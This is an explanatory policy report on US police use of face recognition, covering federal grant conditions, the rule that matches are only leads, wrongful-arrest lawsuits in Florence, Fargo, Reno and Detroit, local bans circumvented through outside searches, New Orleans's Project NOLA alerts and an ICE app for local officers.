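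President Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 did not automatically change awards that states had already accepted. Pennsylvania's award runs until September 30, 2027. Its face recognition condition does not cite the order, but its equipment condition does, so the equipment condition looks more vulnerable to the revocation. The department could stop enforcing either condition by posting a notice, under an exception it wrote into the award.

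In May 2026 the Office of Justice Programs (2026) published 29 conditions that it expects to include in virtually all of its awards for the fiscal year. None of them covers face recognition or includes the order's equipment rules. JAG may still have its face recognition condition, because individual awards usually have additional terms specific to their program, and a face recognition rule would most likely be one of those. The list does have a condition encouraging bans on texting while driving, which the department had traced to a 2009 executive order.

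The 2026 list also shows that the department can attach legal liability to what recipients sign. Recipients must now agree that their compliance with federal civil rights law is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, including for the purposes of the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from people who obtain it falsely. They certify that they run no programs that violate those laws, and the condition singles out diversity programs. In principle, the certification would also cover a police force that used face recognition in an illegally discriminatory way. The department did not write it for that purpose, but it could attach the same liability to a statement about face recognition.

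### What states did with the wording

Pennsylvania's award letter required the state to give subrecipients information on "all pertinent award requirements". The letter did not include a version of the conditions written for police departments, so each state has to produce its own.

North Carolina copied the face recognition condition word for word. The North Carolina Governor's Crime Commission says in an introductory note that the federal terms apply to the commission and to everyone it funds, but also that "Recipient" refers to the commission. A police chief who applies that definition to the face recognition condition would conclude that the money is available once the commission has a policy. The commission could reply that the note also requires the chief to have one. A lawyer could argue either side, but the chief probably wouldn't hire a lawyer to settle the question.

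The commission is stricter about state requirements. A state statute requires subrecipients to submit a board-approved conflict-of-interest policy before the commission releases any money. Certain police agencies must report their traffic stops to the state within 60 days, and those that don't cannot receive law enforcement grants through the state. North Carolina therefore already has a process for collecting a policy before releasing money, and could use it for face recognition.

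Oregon removed the ambiguity in its terms for a related federal grant, the Byrne State Crisis Intervention Program. Its *Byrne FFY 2024 SCIP Award Special Conditions* replaces "recipient" with "grantee", meaning the body that receives money from the state. A local agency that buys face recognition must therefore itself have the policy, but it still has to show the policy only to the Justice Department, and only on request. The program's terms deal with drug courts, mental health crises and extreme risk protection, so few of its grantees are likely to want face recognition.

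The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Grant Special Conditions, Reporting Requirements and Project Due Dates* (2026) lists 88 conditions for police and other agencies that receive JAG money through a violent crime program. None mentions face recognition, drones or body cameras. Fourteen concern interference with federal law enforcement, mostly over immigration, and several of these require their provisions to be included in any subaward at any tier.

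Virginia more likely left out the face recognition condition because it has been updating an old template that predates the condition than because it had a good reason. The state's document, dated March 2026, still refers subrecipients to the federal spending restrictions for fiscal 2021. However, a state has to pass on only the applicable conditions, and Virginia's officials may have expected nobody in the program to buy face recognition. The federal award behind the program may also have different terms from the 2024 ones.

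An old template can keep a requirement as well as lose one. Virginia still requires the signed body armor certification, though by 2024 the bureau had stopped requiring it and only encouraged it. Virginia's DNA condition also lacks the federal exception for genealogy, so a subrecipient needs the bureau's written approval before putting any profile into a private database.

Virginia, like North Carolina, can make a policy a condition of payment. Its Department of Criminal Justice Services can attach an "action item" to an award, and staff cannot approve a claim until the subrecipient has dealt with it. A grant monitor could list a face recognition policy as an action item without waiting for the federal government to act.

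### Condition 50 rewritten

Nearly everything that condition 50 lacks already exists somewhere in the JAG terms. A version that borrowed from its neighbors might read:

> No one may use this award, including through a subaward or contract at any tier, to pay for face recognition for a law enforcement agency until (1) that agency has a written policy under which a match is only an investigative lead and officers need other evidence before they seek an arrest; (2) the agency's chief has certified in writing that the policy is in force, and the recipient has sent the policy and certification to the Bureau of Justice Assistance; (3) a federal laboratory has tested the algorithm, and the results meet an accuracy standard that the bureau has published; (4) everyone who will run or review searches has completed a training course that the bureau has approved; and (5) the bureau has read the policy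 and released the money in writing. The agency must report each quarter how many searches it ran, how many arrests followed, and how many of those arrests it later found to be mistaken. The award will not reimburse face recognition costs incurred before the release date. Recipients may use award money for reasonable costs of complying.

This example uses a hypothetical department of twelve officers, two of whom together run about four searches a month. The fiscal 2024 terms require a separate justification for any consultant who charges more than $650 a day, so that rate serves as a rough, fairly generous price for the work. The hours below are assumptions, chosen to show which changes are expensive.

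| Change | Borrowed from | Work for the department | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to the agency that uses the software, at any tier | Drones; body cameras (2024) | None | $0 |
| Minimum content for the policy | Extreme risk programs; forensic genealogy | Two days adapting a model policy | $1,300 |
| Signed certification, sent in advance | Body armor | One hour | $81 |
| Tested algorithm | Body armor | One hour checking a list | $81 |
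| Training | Task forces | Four hours for each of two officers | $650 |
| Quarterly figures | Forensic genealogy | Ten minutes a search, two hours a report | $1,300 |
| Money locked until the bureau reads the policy | The chief executive's certification | Waiting | Delay |

The total is about $3,400 in the first year and perhaps $1,300 a year after that, mostly for reporting. The training cost depends heavily on who the condition covers. If all twelve officers had to take the course, training would cost $3,900, more than everything else in the table combined.

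The two changes that would help most would take the department very little work. Naming the agency that uses the software would make clear whose policy counts, and submitting the policy beforehand would give at least one person outside the department a copy. Meeting minimum content requirements would take more work, but a small department could adapt the 2017 model policy.

The accuracy standard is the hardest part to write. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, tests face recognition algorithms and publishes their error rates, but it does not certify products for police use. The bureau would have to choose a pass mark, and an algorithm that passed on clear photographs could still do badly on a blurry still from a shop's camera. Vendors would have to supply the evidence that their products met the standard, so the main effects on the department would be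 a narrower choice of products and possibly a higher price.

Withholding the money would shift work to the bureau or the states. If nobody had time to read the policies, departments would wait months, or a clerk would approve every policy unread. The sentence about earlier costs matters because JAG's current terms generally let a recipient spend its own money while a withholding condition is in place and claim it back once the office lifts the condition. Without an exception to those terms, a department could buy the software and start searching before anyone had read its policy.

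Most of the burden is fixed, so it is heaviest for small awards. JAG has a separate reporting category for direct local awards under $25,000. For a department with an award just under that limit, $3,400 is about 14 percent of the award. For one with a $10,000 award, it is about a third, even if the award can cover it. Some departments that small would sensibly decide not to buy face recognition. Others would ask a larger agency to run their searches, and the rewritten condition would not apply if that agency had bought its software with other money.

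## Face recognition matches and the rule that they are only leads

The federal grant condition requires a department to have a policy but lets the department decide what goes in it. Many departments have included the rule that a match is only a lead, but some of their detectives have still arrested people on little more than a match.

### Why the closest face may belong to someone else

Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template. It then scores and ranks the photos in the gallery by how close their templates are to the probe photo's template. The score measures resemblance, not the probability that two photos show the same person, which also depends on who is in the gallery.

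The St. Louis area's system holds more than 250,000 booking photos, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025). Suppose each photo shows a different person, and one person in 50,000 looks enough like the man in a probe photo to get a high score. The gallery would contain about five lookalikes, whether or not it also contained the man. A larger gallery is more likely to include him, but it would also contain more lookalikes, about 200 in ten million photos.

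Suppose the culprit is in the gallery half the time, and the software ranks him first in nine out of ten of those searches. The top candidate is then the culprit in only 45 percent of searches. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are hard to find. The software is almost perfect in laboratory tests with clear photos, but Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Post that nobody has independently tested it the way police use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list. In federal tests in 2019, some programs misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified White men.

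Police often check a match by showing the candidate's photo to a witness or by comparing the two faces themselves. Neither check adds much evidence, because the software picked the candidate for looking like the culprit. Suppose a witness would pick out the real culprit 90 percent of the time and a close lookalike 80 percent of the time. If the witness picks the top candidate, the chance that he is the culprit rises from 45 percent to about 48 percent. Evidence unrelated to his face can raise that chance far more. If phone records would place half of all culprits near the scene but only one in a hundred innocent lookalikes, finding that the candidate's phone was there would raise it from 45 percent to about 98 percent.

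Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that police who put such a candidate in a lineup may in effect trick the witness. Examiners can be misled too. In a 2012 study by a University College London neuroscientist, fingerprint examiners were more likely to declare a false match when a computer had ranked that print first.

The rule's effect depends heavily on what a department accepts as "other evidence". If a lineup counts, a detective can follow the rule and still learn almost nothing new about the suspect.

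### The Washington Post's count

The Post's reporters tried to find out how often police arrested people on a match without independent evidence. Most departments don't have to report that they use face recognition, and few keep records of it. From government contracts, press reports and public records requests, the reporters identified 75 departments that use the technology. Forty of these shared records of cases that led to arrests. Only 23 of the 40 gave enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match.

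Fifteen of the 23 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people whom the software had picked out without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One officer called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in a police report.

Fifteen out of 23 is 65 percent, but that figure is not an estimate for American police in general. Clearview AI, a vendor, has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its software, and the Post could check fewer than one percent of that number. The 23 were also not a random sample. The Post's figure may be too low if departments that keep good records are more careful than most, or too high if some came to the reporters' attention because of a bad case. Including the 17 departments with thin records, the share could be as low as 38 percent (15 of 40) if all 17 corroborated every match,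 or as high as 80 percent (32 of 40) if each made at least one arrest without corroboration.

The Post's count shows that police broke the rule in at least a dozen states, and in most of the places where an outsider could check. Because the Post counted departments, the result doesn't show what share of arrests lacked other evidence or how many of the people arrested were innocent. A detective may also have had evidence that never made it into the file, although the departments that denied arresting people on AI alone declined to provide documents to support their denials.

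The Post also found that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after a match, including Christopher Gatlin. After two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis, a detective ran a face recognition search on a still from a blurry video that showed one attacker in a hood and surgical mask. The system's user manual called for high-quality images. The city's policy told officers that results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision".

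Besides the match, the detective did get an identification from the guard. Eight months after the attack, officers showed six photos to the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first pointed to a different man. An officer encouraged him to picture the men in stocking caps, and the guard then chose Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence police had when they filed their complaint. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. In 2024 a judge watched the video of the lineup and ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification, and they dropped the charges. The detective said in court that he did not consider his steps a reliable way to identify a suspect.

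### The Florence lawsuit

In Florence, Kentucky, the Post found four arrests that followed a match without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were pending when the story appeared in January 2025. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the officers, writing, "We have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods."

A federal judge has since let a lawsuit over another Florence arrest proceed. Police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next year after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Osorio alleges in his complaint that department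 policy treats face recognition only as a source of leads and bars officers from identifying someone by it alone. He also alleges that Kilmer did not adequately investigate or verify his identity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

Kilmer also argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless the right they violated was already clear. In early November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith let the case go ahead. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that Kilmer did not have immunity at this stage.

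Judges deciding whether to dismiss a case this early assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Meredith decided only that the arrest Osorio describes would be unlawful. Nobody has yet decided whether the arrest happened that way, and Kilmer can raise immunity again once there is evidence. Other federal courts don't have to follow the ruling, though lawyers elsewhere will cite it.

Osorio's claim rests on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable seizures. An officer who breaks department policy does not automatically violate the Constitution, so the policy alone would not have given Osorio a federal claim. The policy may still help him as evidence that Kilmer knew better.

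Meredith also saw "good reason" to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. A judge who reviews a warrant application is often the last person outside the police who can ask for more evidence before an arrest, but the judge has to know that police ran a face search. In the St. Louis case, police wrote in their complaint only that Gatlin "has been identified". Only seven states have a law that explicitly requires disclosure. According to the reporters' summary on the Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI* page, authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the search.

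Defendants who do find out can ask a court to throw out the evidence. In Ohio, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) and other groups defended a ruling that did so. NACDL's *State v. Tolbert brief* argues that a face search result can't serve as a positive identification, and that the detective got a search warrant by making intentionally or recklessly false statements. This remedy can help guilty defendants as well as innocent ones, which makes it unpopular with prosecutors. It also gives detectives a reason to follow the rule even when nobody would sue.

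### A search in West Fargo, an arrest by Fargo

The complaint in Osorio's case is about one detective's work, while the arrest of Angela Lipps involved at least two police departments and a prosecutor's office.

According to O'Neal, who writes for the legal site FindLaw, U.S. marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old from Elizabethton, Tennessee, in July 2025 on bank fraud charges from Fargo, North Dakota. Lipps says she had never visited North Dakota, and according to her bank records she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place. She left jail in December, after about six months, and prosecutors dismissed the charges (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

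Fargo's police have no face recognition software. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar case and ran the suspects' fake IDs through their own system (Ratanpal, 2026). That search led to Lipps. Fargo's detectives normally use the North Dakota State and Local Intelligence Center and wrongly assumed their surveillance photos had gone there as well, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). Fargo's chief said he and his executive staff had not known West Fargo owned a system (WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*).

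When one agency runs the face recognition search and another makes the arrest, each can assume that the other has checked the match. The county prosecutor's office also reviewed the Fargo case before it went forward. One request for bank records would probably have stopped the case.

The police changed their account within weeks. In WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, the chief said he didn't know for certain what involvement, if any, Lipps had in the fraud, but maintained that the charges rested on more than face recognition. On March 24, 2026, he said that investigators had overlooked steps, but he did not admit that the arrest was illegal. He apologized to the community but not to Lipps.

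Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck on September 15, 2026, alleging five counts, including civil rights violations and malicious prosecution. She wants $10 million and a jury trial (Coen, 2026, *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*). The city has asked the judge to dismiss the suit, Electric 94.9 reported on December 2 (*Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit*, 2026).

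Fargo has since changed its rules. Detectives may now use only state or federal bodies for face searches, not another department's system. Unit commanders must be involved before anyone uses the technology and must track every submission (Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026)). West Fargo isn't bound by these rules and could still run the same search, but Fargo's detectives couldn't use the result. The state center's software can also pick out an innocent lookalike, so a detective who gets a name from the center still has to check where that person was on the day of the crime. The training that the chief promised for all police staff is therefore at least as important as the new list of approved searchers.

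An identification can also reach a detective without any mention that it came from face recognition. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the thief to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition software, without saying who had run it or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, so a detective there could have known the lead-only rule without realizing that it applied.

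### The Reno case and the duty to train

Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in September 2023 after a casino's face recognition software identified him as a man the casino had banned. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, a local newspaper reported that the software had rated the match 100 percent certain, a level of certainty no face recognition system can have. Killinger was carrying several IDs in a name other than the banned man's, including a driver's license with his photo that met federal Real ID standards. He alleges that the police had no probable cause to arrest him.

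By October 2026, the city's liability depended on training, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Under federal civil rights law, a city is liable for an officer's violation only if the plaintiff connects it to a city policy or custom. The Supreme Court ruled in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) that poor training can meet this requirement, but only if the failure to train amounts to "deliberate indifference" to people's rights. That is hard to prove, and courts usually look for a pattern of similar violations.

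Under this standard, a police chief who adopts a lead-only policy but never trains officers to follow it runs little legal risk from the first mistaken arrest. The risk grows after several such arrests, or after well-known cases elsewhere, because it becomes harder to claim that the problem was unforeseeable. A department's policy on its own searches also may not cover outside tips, such as one from a casino's security desk, so officers need training on those too.

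None of the three lawsuits has produced a verdict, and much of what people say about them is still allegation.

| Case | Conceded, or decided by a judge | Still alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | Prosecutors dropped the charges; a judge ruled that an uncorroborated match can't justify an arrest | The detective relied only on the match and did not verify Osorio's identity |
| Fargo | Prosecutors dismissed the charges; the police chief admitted overlooked steps | The detective and the city violated Lipps's civil rights and prosecuted her maliciously |
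| Reno | No ruling yet on whether the city must pay | Officers had no probable cause, and the city is liable for how it trained them |

### Is the software to blame?

Many people in policing and the biometrics industry blame these cases on bad investigations. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* argues that police, not the software, usually make the mistake, and that the software is if anything too good at finding people who look like the suspect.

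Miami police arrested Jason Vernau in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 check, after a face recognition search on an image from the bank's camera. The software had identified him correctly, but he was in the bank that day to cash a legitimate $1,500 check, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. Detectives could have compared the times of the two transactions. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else. Detroit police arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 although he had tattoos covering his arms and the man in the picture did not. Police also credit face recognition with successes. Federal investigators used it after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol and backed it up with location data and social media posts, in an investigation that led to more than 1,200 convictions.

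But the software is part of the problem too. A lineup can test an ordinary tip, but after a face search it mostly repeats what the software has already measured, so the habit of relying on lineups, already imperfect, becomes much more dangerous. A match can also make police discount good evidence. Officers arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on the match to reject his alibi (CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*). Prosecutors and police have since cleared him, and he is suing. In ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers argue that police let the software "stand in for an investigation".

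Vendors and agencies could also prevent some mistakes before a detective sees a name. The St. Louis system accepted a picture of a man in a hood and mask despite the manual's guidance to use high-quality images. A setting that rejected such pictures would work even if the detective had never read the policy, though police would lose some leads.

If the failure lies mainly in investigation, the sensible response is to adopt a stricter rule about investigation and have someone check that police follow it, as Detroit has done.

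### Detroit's court-enforced version

Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a store. The state's software had returned hundreds of possible matches to a surveillance image, and a trained state examiner picked out his photo. She later said in a deposition that his facial hair, lips and cheeks had impressed her. Michigan's state police said they rely on investigators to corroborate the leads the agency sends out.

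The ACLU sued on Williams's behalf, and the city settled in June 2024. It paid him $300,000, the same amount that Woodbridge paid Parks, but Detroit also agreed to change how its police work:

- Officers may not seek an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead, or on such a lead plus a photo lineup.
- They may not put someone in a lineup because of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
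- The department trains officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The department audits every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Detroit's terms on lineups are its biggest improvement on the usual policy wording. By Yu and Wessler's count, tainted lineups led to at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests they list. A policy that forbids arrests on "a match alone" would arguably have permitted all seven, but Detroit's would not have. The court's role matters just as much, because Williams's lawyers can go back to the judge if Detroit's police ignore the terms. A resident of Florence or Fargo has to wait for a wrongful arrest and then sue.

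The audit covers past cases, so it could identify people whom police arrested on weak evidence years before the settlement. This is useful because those people may never have learned that police used a face search. But the department audits its own files and could easily miss a case in which a detective didn't mention the search.

Detroit police made three of the 14 arrests, in 2019, 2020 and 2023. The list shows none there since the settlement, but five elsewhere, in Jacksonville Beach, Phoenix, New York City, Fargo and Orlando. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the settlement helped. At the earlier rate of three known wrongful arrests in five years, Detroit would be expected to have about 1.2 in the next two years, and there would be a 30 percent chance of seeing none even if the settlement had changed nothing. The city's police chief had also already announced tighter rules in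 2023, after Porcha Woodruff, one of the three people arrested, sued. And the list covers only arrests that became public, and omits Osorio's in 2024.

The agreement binds one department, and the court's power to enforce it expires in 2028. The city could then keep the rules as department policy or loosen them. Indiana has put a similar protection into state law, which covers more than one department and doesn't depend on a city losing or settling a lawsuit. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

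## Local limits on face recognition and searches run by others

Detroit's settlement limits what police may do with a face recognition match. More than 20 jurisdictions have gone further and banned their police from using the technology, according to Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU. But a local ban binds only the government that adopts it. Police in a neighboring town, a state intelligence office, a private camera network or a federal agency can still run the search, and an officer who works under a ban can ask them to run it or accept results they send.

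Whether an officer breaks a local ban by having someone else run a face recognition search depends on the ban's wording. It may cover requesting and receiving results, or only operating the software. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans, and officials in the Massachusetts cities of Boston, Easthampton and Northampton said police could still use the technology or get results through other agencies.

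### Asking the neighbors

In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban police use of face recognition. Under its Administrative Code, no city department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information that comes from it. A department that inadvertently receives a result doesn't violate the ban if it did not "request or solicit" the result and logs it in an annual report. Although the ban itself doesn't list requesting, an officer who asks for a search can't rely on this exception.

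In January 2021 the police department told all its officers that the ban extended to results "from city or non-city entities". The ban's own wording is less clear. It covers face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", and another agency's software is not city-issued. A lawyer could argue that outside searches are therefore legal, but the exception for unsolicited results would then make little sense.

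Officers asked for outside searches before and after that bulletin. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) told the city's Board of Supervisors that in May 2020 one officer had sent pictures from two robberies and an assault on an elderly man to a fusion center. In June 2021 another officer sent footage of a stabbing suspect to a fusion center and, six days later, to the police in Daly City. None of the searches produced a match. The department counted four requests, while the Washington Post counted at least five, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The counts may differ because one of the department's four requests covered two crimes.

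Poor training may explain the first officer's requests, because the ban took effect in July 2019 and the department didn't hold its first training on it until September 2020. But poor training doesn't explain the second officer's requests, which came five months after the written bulletin.

The department reported these figures itself, more than two and a half years after the first request, and did not explain how it had looked for others. The San Francisco Police Department lists a face recognition addendum to its surveillance reports for 2022, but none for 2023 or 2024. This may mean that nobody asked for a search in those years or that nobody checked. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, sued in July 2024 and alleged that the violations were more widespread than police admit, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

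The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019) lets residents sue over violations, but they must first notify the city in writing and give it 30 days to correct the problem. If the city corrects it, they can't sue. A successful plaintiff can win a court order and legal fees, but the ordinance doesn't provide for damages. This process works for a continuing violation, such as a camera that the board never approved, but it fits a face search badly because the search is over quickly. The department could plausibly respond to a complaint by deleting the result and holding another training session.

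Under the City Council's *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020), Austin, Texas, may not use face recognition, "nor information obtained from such facial recognition technology", for criminal investigations. This covers running the software and using its results, but it doesn't mention asking another department to run a search. An officer who asked for a search and got no match could argue that the city had used neither the technology nor information from it.

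Austin's police recorded 13 requests to a neighboring department, according to Biometric Update. Some may have been allowed under the resolution's exception for "imminent threat or danger". Police need the city manager's approval to use the exception, and the city must promptly give the council and the public full details. Biometric Update credits the count to the Washington Post's investigation, not to a disclosure by the city. The resolution has no penalty and gives residents no right to sue.

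The council returned to the subject in February 2026 and passed a resolution called the TRUST Act. The resolution directed the city manager to draft an ordinance on how Austin discloses and approves surveillance technology, and gave departments 270 days to write their policies. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act*, one member wanted a postponement because some colleagues had been given about three days to understand a 17-page policy.

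The Berkeley Municipal Code has the clearest wording of the three. City officials may not "obtain, retain, request, access, or use" face recognition or information from it. But if police receive evidence about a specific crime without intentionally soliciting it, they may keep it, even if face recognition may have produced it. If a neighboring department regularly volunteers results, Berkeley's police can receive them without asking.

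| City | Operating the software | Asking another agency to search | Using a result that arrives unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Barred | Barred by implication | Allowed if logged |
| Austin | Barred, except for imminent threats | Not mentioned | City manager must approve, and the city must report it |
| Berkeley | Barred | Barred by name | Allowed for evidence about a specific crime |

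Better wording would help in Austin, but San Francisco's wording was good enough, and two officers there still asked other agencies to run searches. The city's code did not require those agencies to refuse. A fusion center could adopt its own rule against running a search for an officer whose city forbids it. The FBI already sets terms for departments that search its photo system, so there is precedent for a gallery's owner imposing conditions.

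### Project NOLA's cameras in New Orleans

Until 2022, New Orleans didn't allow its police to use face recognition, although they had done so for years, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The city council then allowed some searches at the mayor's request.

Accounts of the 2022 ordinance describe limits on the kind of face recognition search, the reason for it and who held the software. In *Project Dystopia*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Agaro (2025) describes a rule that limited police to searches in specific cases of violent crime. Bolts, a magazine that covers local criminal justice, adds that face recognition had to be a last resort. The ordinance also forbids automated face recognition for ongoing surveillance, according to *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025), a factsheet from the campaign group MediaJustice.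 Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), said local law did not allow "this type of live facial recognition from a third-party entity".

The third party was Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. It buys and places the cameras, maintains the database of suspects and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. More than 200 of its cameras can recognize faces. When one of them matched a passerby to someone in the database, an app alerted New Orleans police officers on their phones. The alerts continued for at least two years, until the police paused them in April 2025 amid questions from the Washington Post, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). Lagarde says he was open about the technology from the start.

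The searches that the council had approved begin with a crime and a picture of a suspect, while a live system checks everyone who walks past. Suppose each of 200 cameras captures 2,000 faces a day, and the software wrongly matches one passerby in 100,000 to someone on the watchlist. The system would scan 400,000 faces and send four false alerts every day. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a small error rate matters more on a busy street than in a single investigation. An officer who gets a live alert also has minutes to act and can't wait for phone or bank records.

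The city didn't control the watchlist either. The ACLU calls it secretive and privately maintained. Lagarde told NPR that his group passes on information once it reaches a certain level, giving the examples of how often people sell drugs, what kind they sell and who is armed. He may have been describing the camera network in general, not only face matches. Still, he set the threshold, and drug sales on their own are not violent crimes.

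The pause stopped the automatic alerts to police but not the scanning. It applied at first to the police district that includes the French Quarter, and a few weeks later to the whole city, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. In May 2025 ten men escaped from the city's jail, and Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that face recognition got credit for the capture of two of them. Project NOLA's staff were still receiving the alerts and passing suspects' locations to police by phone and text. Staff can catch an obvious mismatch, but the police were still getting the results of live scanning by a private group. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick called this use of face recognition "well within our boundaries of the ordinance".

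The council considered changing the rule to fit the practice with Ordinance 35,137, which would have authorized live face recognition. New Orleans would have become the first American city with a formal program of that kind. The council postponed the discussion several times, and Oliver Thomas, the member behind the proposal, withdrew it in August 2025. A spokesperson for his mayoral campaign said it needed "further study on impacts" and mentioned legal questions about a new state law on immigration enforcement.

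Kirkpatrick has supported a live face recognition system that the city would run without Project NOLA and with limits on its use. Civil liberties groups would dislike the scanning just as much, but the council could decide who goes on the watchlist and demand records. It has much less power over a nonprofit that owns its own cameras.

### An immigration app for local officers

Section 287(g) of federal immigration law lets ICE authorize state and local officers to do some immigration work under its supervision. One version, the Task Force Model, lets them arrest immigrants on ICE's behalf during routine police duties. About 1,300 agencies take part, according to Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026), an NPR report from June.

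ICE planned to give these officers a face recognition app called the Task Force Module, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026). An officer photographs a person's face, and the app compares it with more than 250 million government records, including visa records. The app then displays an instruction either not to detain or arrest the person under ICE's jurisdiction, or to contact ICE with a reference code for more information.

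It isn't clear how many local officers have the app. The document gives a launch date of September 24, 2025, but 404 Media could not establish when, or whether, ICE had rolled it out. An app called Mobile Identify, which seems to be the same one, appeared in Google's app store in November 2025 and disappeared soon afterward. The Department of Homeland Security declined to tell NPR more about how police use it.

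The size of the gallery is a concern because a larger gallery contains more lookalikes. At the previous section's illustrative rate of one lookalike in 50,000 people, a gallery of 250 million different people would contain 5,000 lookalikes. The real figure depends on the algorithm, the quality of the photo and how many records belong to the same person. The officer sees an instruction or a code instead of a list of candidates, so they have less chance to notice that the software has picked the wrong person.

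Local bans may not cover some police uses of this tool. San Francisco's ban covers software on "City-issued" devices, so an officer who ran the app on a city phone would violate it, but one who used a federal phone might not. Austin's resolution restricts use "by the City", and an officer acting under ICE's authority could claim to be working for the federal government. A court could reject either argument.

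A city can avoid the problem by refusing to sign an agreement with ICE, unless its state requires one. Florida and Texas have passed laws that require local agencies to assist with immigration enforcement and sign 287(g) agreements, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center (ILRC, 2026). Texas's Highway Patrol has also joined the program. Austin's resolution doesn't bind state troopers, so if a trooper who stops a driver in Austin has the app, the city's ban doesn't protect the driver. The driver also can't use a city election to remove the officials who approved the search.

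On paper, federal rules are stronger when local police work under ICE's direction than when they use software their city bought. OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI apply to anyone who uses a system on a federal agency's behalf, which seems to include these officers. So the duties to test the system, assess its impact and train its users should also apply when local police use the app.

ICE's privacy office decided that existing privacy paperwork was "sufficient currently" and would cover the agency's face recognition app for local police for three years, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. People get no notice when an officer scans them. The government keeps each photograph for 15 years, whether or not it matches a record, and ICE acknowledged that some of the people photographed could be US citizens.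 It is unclear how local officers would be trained, who would audit their searches and how someone could challenge a wrong match. Homeland Security says its methods are constitutional and that ICE respects civil liberties and privacy. Six Democratic members of Congress have proposed a bill that would eliminate the local version of the app.

### What state laws can reach

A state law on police face recognition applies both to the department that asks for a search and to the neighboring department that runs it. At least 18 states considered bills on police face recognition over about five years, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement*, a National Conference of State Legislatures brief by Ezeh, Widgery and Canada. The states that passed laws took quite different approaches.

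Washington's 2020 law regulates the agency that uses the software. Government entities must produce an accountability report, test the technology, train their staff and follow rules on data management and security. They need a warrant or court order for ongoing surveillance, real-time identification or tracking. Colorado passed similar requirements in 2022. Under Washington's law, New Orleans police would have needed a judge's permission to run live alerts themselves, but they might still have argued that Project NOLA was the user and they were only receiving tips.

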